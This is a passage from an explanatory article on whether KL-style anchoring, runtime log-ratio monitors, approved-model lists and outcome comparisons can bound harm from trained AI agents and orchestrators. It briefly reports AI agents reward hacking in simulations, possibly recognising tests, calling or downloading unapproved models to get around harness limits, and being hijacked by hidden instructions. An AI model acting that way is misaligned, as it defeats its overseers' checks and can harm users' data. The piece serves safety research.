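Some of these changes are already part of products or research. According to Zhang, Kimi K2.6 came with a preview feature, Claw Groups, that coordinates agents from different vendors. In the literature surveyed up to May 2026, Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop, so a developer can't assume that training has fixed the length of a task.

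Memory lets divergence build up across short tasks. Suppose the trained agent diverges from the reference by 0.1 nats in each session and leaves notes for the next one. After fifty sessions, the total is 5 nats. If the reference has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a particular disaster in the fiftieth session, the trained agent's chance could be as high as 41 per cent, compared with at most 1.2 per cent for a single session with no history.

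Divergence adds up across repeated attempts in the same way. If a user runs an agent 16 times and keeps the result that passes the most tests, every run can affect which result is kept. The relevant divergence can then be up to 16 times that of a single run, even if the comparison system also gets 16 attempts.

### A new subagent under the same orchestrator

Suppose a company uses an anchored orchestrator to maintain its servers. When a disk fills up, the orchestrator instructs a subagent to delete either a list of named files or whatever looks unnecessary. The reference model gives the vague instruction in 10 per cent of tasks and the trained orchestrator gives it in 40 per cent, which is a divergence of 0.31 nats.

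The original subagent deletes customer data once in 100,000 tasks when given the vague instruction. The company then switches to a newer model that does so once in 50 tasks. Neither subagent deletes customer data when given a list of files.

| Rate of lost customer data | Original subagent | New subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference orchestrator | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 |
| Trained orchestrator | 4 in a million | 1 in 125 |

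The orchestrator's weights and its divergence of 0.31 nats are the same in both columns. Training the orchestrator made the loss four times as common with either subagent. Replacing the subagent made it 2,000 times as common, and no penalty on the orchestrator could have prevented that. If the company had tested only the reference with the original subagent, it would expect one loss in a million tasks, but the real rate would be 8,000 times that.

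The orchestrator's context may contain no sign of the mistake. Moonshot AI says each subagent in Kimi's swarm keeps its own notes and reports only its key conclusions.

Measuring how far the new system diverges from the one the company tested would not help much, because differences in wording between the two subagent models would be large enough to hide everything else.

### The premises of the full claim

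The full claim would be that a deployed agent will rarely cause a given harm because training anchored it. No developer appears to have published this claim. It needs five premises, and a developer could document some of them today:

| Premise | What a developer could document today |
|---|---|
| The reference is a fixed model that the developer has good reason to trust | Yes: which model it is, how the developer trained it and how it behaved in tests |
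| The total divergence over a whole task is small | Yes for sampled tasks, by adding up log-ratios, though the total may not be small |
| The trained system and the comparison system face the same environment | Partly: tool and subagent versions, but not future web pages or users |
| The total covers every component that training changed | Yes: a list of models, masks and coefficients, including whatever writes summaries |
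| The comparison system rarely causes the harm | Only for harms that are fairly common |

The first and last premises are easy to confuse. A developer may trust the reference model as a chatbot without knowing how it behaves when directing 100 subagents.

The last premise is the most expensive to establish. If a system completes n tasks without causing harm, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million tasks without harm. Ruan and colleagues' trained orchestrator cost an average of $0.68 per task, so at that rate the test would cost about $2 million.

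Even when all five premises hold, the limit on the trained system's harm rate can be weak. Suppose the comparison system completes 3,000 tasks without causing harm, which supports a harm rate below 0.1 per cent, and the total divergence is 0.1 nats. The trained system's harm rate can then be as high as 3.7 per cent. Testing the trained system on about 80 tasks and observing no harm would support the same limit.

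Direct testing therefore takes much less effort when testers can recognise the harm. Anchoring could still help if the developer trusts tests of the reference more than tests of the trained agent, perhaps because the trained agent may have learned to recognise tests. The developer would then have to measure divergence in real use as well as in tests.

### Anchoring every agent

A developer who trains both the orchestrator and the subagents could give each agent its own anchor or set one divergence budget for the whole system. Both approaches address the premise about coverage.

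Separate anchors are easy to audit because each agent has its own divergence figure, but the system's total divergence can grow with the number of agents. If each subagent stays within 0.03 nats, the total can reach 3 nats with 100 subagents and 9 nats with 300. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference models, the upper bound on its probability rises from 26 to 70 per cent, before counting the orchestrator's own divergence.

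A shared budget fixes the total divergence but lets training allocate it wherever it increases reward most, so all 3 nats might go to the one subagent that can write to a production database. A developer could prevent this by also setting a tighter limit for agents that have dangerous tools.

Either way, the developer has to compute reference probabilities for every subagent's tokens. In the earlier swarm, that meant 2 million tokens instead of 2,000. A shared budget also discourages delegation. Neither approach covers an outside model or any change made after training.

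### Restricting which models an agent can call

A harness can refuse to start any subagent that isn't on an approved list. This check needs no log-ratios and works for closed models too. It would have prevented the accident in the server example, as long as the company tested each new subagent before approving it.

The list has to specify exact versions, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. The developer gives up automatic upgrades and has to repeat the tests for each new version. The developer also has to restrict the agent's network access. Otherwise the agent could write a program that calls or downloads another model, as some agents did in Rank and colleagues' tests.

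An approved model can still receive a bad instruction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, warns that blocking individual unsafe actions doesn't ensure that a whole task ends safely. It recommends measuring the safety of both individual actions and whole tasks.

### Penalising the states an agent reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising differences in the situations an agent reaches as well as in its choices. The penalty uses the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

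One example is a simulated system that gives insulin to diabetic patients. The reward includes the cost of insulin, so the trained policy makes each dose slightly smaller than the base policy would. These small differences leave patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty directly compares the glucose levels under the two policies.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a small total divergence limits every outcome, because the action penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison is an average per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average of 0.01 nats per step allows the occupancy measures to diverge by up to 1 nat.

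They also recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ². KL takes the ratio of an action's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the trained policy's actions. χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it grows much faster when a rare action becomes common. If the reference policy takes an action one time in a million and the trained policy takes it half the time, KL is 6.2 nats and χ² is about 250,000.

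Their main theorem concerns a proxy reward (the one used in training) that has a correlation of r with the true reward over the base policy's states and actions. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action distributions fail to give a general guarantee of this kind. Their own guarantee covers the average true reward and doesn't directly limit the probability of a particular disaster.

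They tested the penalties in simulations where training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato-watering robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
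| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The action penalty prevented the worst reward hacking in all four simulations. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, however, it left the true reward close to the base policy's level, while the occupancy penalties improved it. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer without access to the true reward would struggle to find. In the traffic simulation, penalties on states alone did worse than the action penalty.

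Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, the method also needs trajectories in which the reference policy uses the tools itself, and a second network trained to distinguish the states the two policies reach. That network will have little data on states that the reference almost never reaches.

For chatbots, the action and occupancy approaches are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once language models used tools, but whether they do depends on what the developer counts as a state. If the state is the agent's entire context, each state has only one possible history, and the occupancy KL is the discounted sum of the action divergences, so wording counts as much as it does for a chatbot. A developer could define the state more coarsely, for example by which files exist and how much money the agent has spent. The penalty would then ignore wording, but it would also miss any harm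 that the description leaves out.

A later test was less encouraging. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe policy and a reward-hacking policy. The test used four simple grid worlds, two divergences and two ways of deriving the policies, with ten runs for each of the 16 combinations. In nine combinations, no penalty strength produced this ranking in any run.

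This standard is stricter than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, who counted any improvement on the base policy. A penalty could fail the stricter test and still lead to a safe policy somewhat better than the original. Opryshko and colleagues propose a different method that predicts how learning from each new experience would change the agent and rejects experiences that would make the agent worse by its current estimates. The method needs no reference policy, but they tested it only on grid worlds and simulated robots, and it too operates only during training.

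### Computing log-ratios while the agent runs

A developer could keep the reference model loaded in deployment and compute the log-ratio of every action before the harness runs it. This would show divergence on real prompts and with real tools, which training logs can't show.

Scoring text is faster than writing it because a model can process all the tokens of a finished command at once. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor took a median of 123 to 159 milliseconds to score a tool call. A reference as large as a leading model would need far more hardware.

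An alarm on the total log-ratio would go off in almost every long task, because small differences in wording add up. An alarm on single actions is more practical. A typical 40-token command would have a log-ratio of about 0.2 nats. If the policy takes an action half the time and the reference takes it one time in a million, the log-ratio is 13.1 nats, so an alarm set at 10 nats would catch it.

The same alarm would miss the problem in the server example, because the orchestrator's vague instruction has a log-ratio of only 1.4 nats and the deletion comes from a subagent that has no reference. It would also miss a malicious web page that affects the policy and the reference equally. For slower drift, a developer could use the method in *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, which learns how a score normally behaves and raises an alarm when the score departs from that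 pattern for long enough.

Companies that use another developer's model usually can't compute the log-ratio, because the providers of leading models hide token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues instead had a small open model score the calls of agents whose probabilities they couldn't see. Across seven sets of tasks, the open model gave a correct call a higher likelihood than an incorrect one 55 to 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In some kinds of task, the more likely calls were more often wrong, because the obvious choice was a mistake. An action's probability under another model is therefore a weak guide to whether the action is right.

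Asking the open model directly whether a call was correct often worked better. Sending the less trustworthy half of the calls to a person raised accuracy among the remaining calls by 5 to 30 percentage points. Few companies could afford to have people check half of a busy agent's actions.

A stricter approach is to enforce a limit during deployment. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, cap each action's probability at a multiple c of its probability under a safe reference:

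constrained policy(a) = min[policy(a), c · reference(a)] / Z

The software can sample an action from the trained policy and, if the action's probability under that policy is more than c times its probability under the reference, reject it with some probability. It repeats this until it accepts an action. As with a quantilizer, the cap applies to every action.

The method chooses c from a record of how the reference behaved and how much harm it caused, so that the expected harm stays near a level the user sets. This guarantee requires a safe reference, stable working conditions and computable probabilities. It holds only on average over tasks, so it doesn't protect every task.

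It would be difficult to apply to a long agent task. The harness can't sample a whole trajectory and then reject it, because its tool calls have already taken effect. It has to cap each action separately, and if each of 20 actions can become twice as likely, the whole sequence can become a million times as likely. The calculation also adds one imaginary observation with the worst possible harm, so meeting a tolerance of one in a million requires about a million recorded tasks.

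Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that designed sequences under constraints. Without the cap, more than 80 per cent of its samples eventually violated the constraints. The cap kept violations near the chosen level, and the best designs came from runs that tolerated violation rates above 60 per cent. These results are useful for a search that discards failures, but they don't show that the cap would prevent rare disasters.

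Runtime monitoring can work without a reference. *ProbGuard* (2025) models an agent's behaviour as transitions between states and estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe one. It adds less than 50 milliseconds for simulated household robots and about 100 for self-driving cars. Unlike a divergence measure, it requires someone to define which states are unsafe.

### Comparing outcomes in the same harness

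Developers can also run the deployed system and the reference on the same tasks, with the same prompts, tools and subagents, and count the harmful outcomes from each. This comparison includes what token-level measures leave out, such as the work of outside models and the effects of programs. Differences in wording matter only if they change the outcome. The comparison doesn't settle which baseline a penalty on outcomes should use during training.

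A developer would need about 2,300 tasks per system to tell a 1 per cent rate from a 2 per cent rate by the usual statistical standards. Telling one in a million from ten in a million would take about a million tasks per system. The tests would have to run in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real environment, because some harms can't be undone. They would also have to run long enough to catch delayed effects, such as a job scheduled for the following week.

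A weak reference can make the comparison misleading. If the reference stops early on most hard tasks, it will cause little harm, and the trained system may look dangerous merely because it gets further. The developer should also compare harm on the tasks each system completes. Even then, both systems could cause harm at the same unacceptable rate.

### What developers' safety documents rely on

Published safety policies don't list anchoring as one of their main safeguards. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It identifies nine common elements, and a limit on divergence from a reference isn't one of them. All 12 policies include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, 11 cover the security of model weights,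 and nine set capability thresholds that require stronger protection. Companies have since revised some of these policies, and Anthropic's had moved from version 2.2 to 3.1 by the time of METR's *Published company policies*.

Documents about particular models use similar kinds of evidence. In October 2025, Anthropic described a safety case as consisting of evidence about a model's capabilities and alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and the reasoning that connects them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers training environments, monitoring of training data and the model's ability to keep secrets. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists monitoring of coding sessions and proposed code changes. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 includes separate tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack the agent while it writes code, uses a computer or browses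 the web.

Of these documents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to an argument from a reference. It gives experience with earlier models as one reason to expect a new model to behave acceptably. That argument relies on how similar models have behaved and doesn't require a measured divergence.

The companies may still train with a divergence penalty, but they don't present one as a main reason to trust a deployed agent. The evidence they do present can also change after release. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The reported incidents took place in other organisations' test environments, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company responded by extending its monitoring to most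 internal use of its leading agents and asking outside testers to follow a set of security practices.
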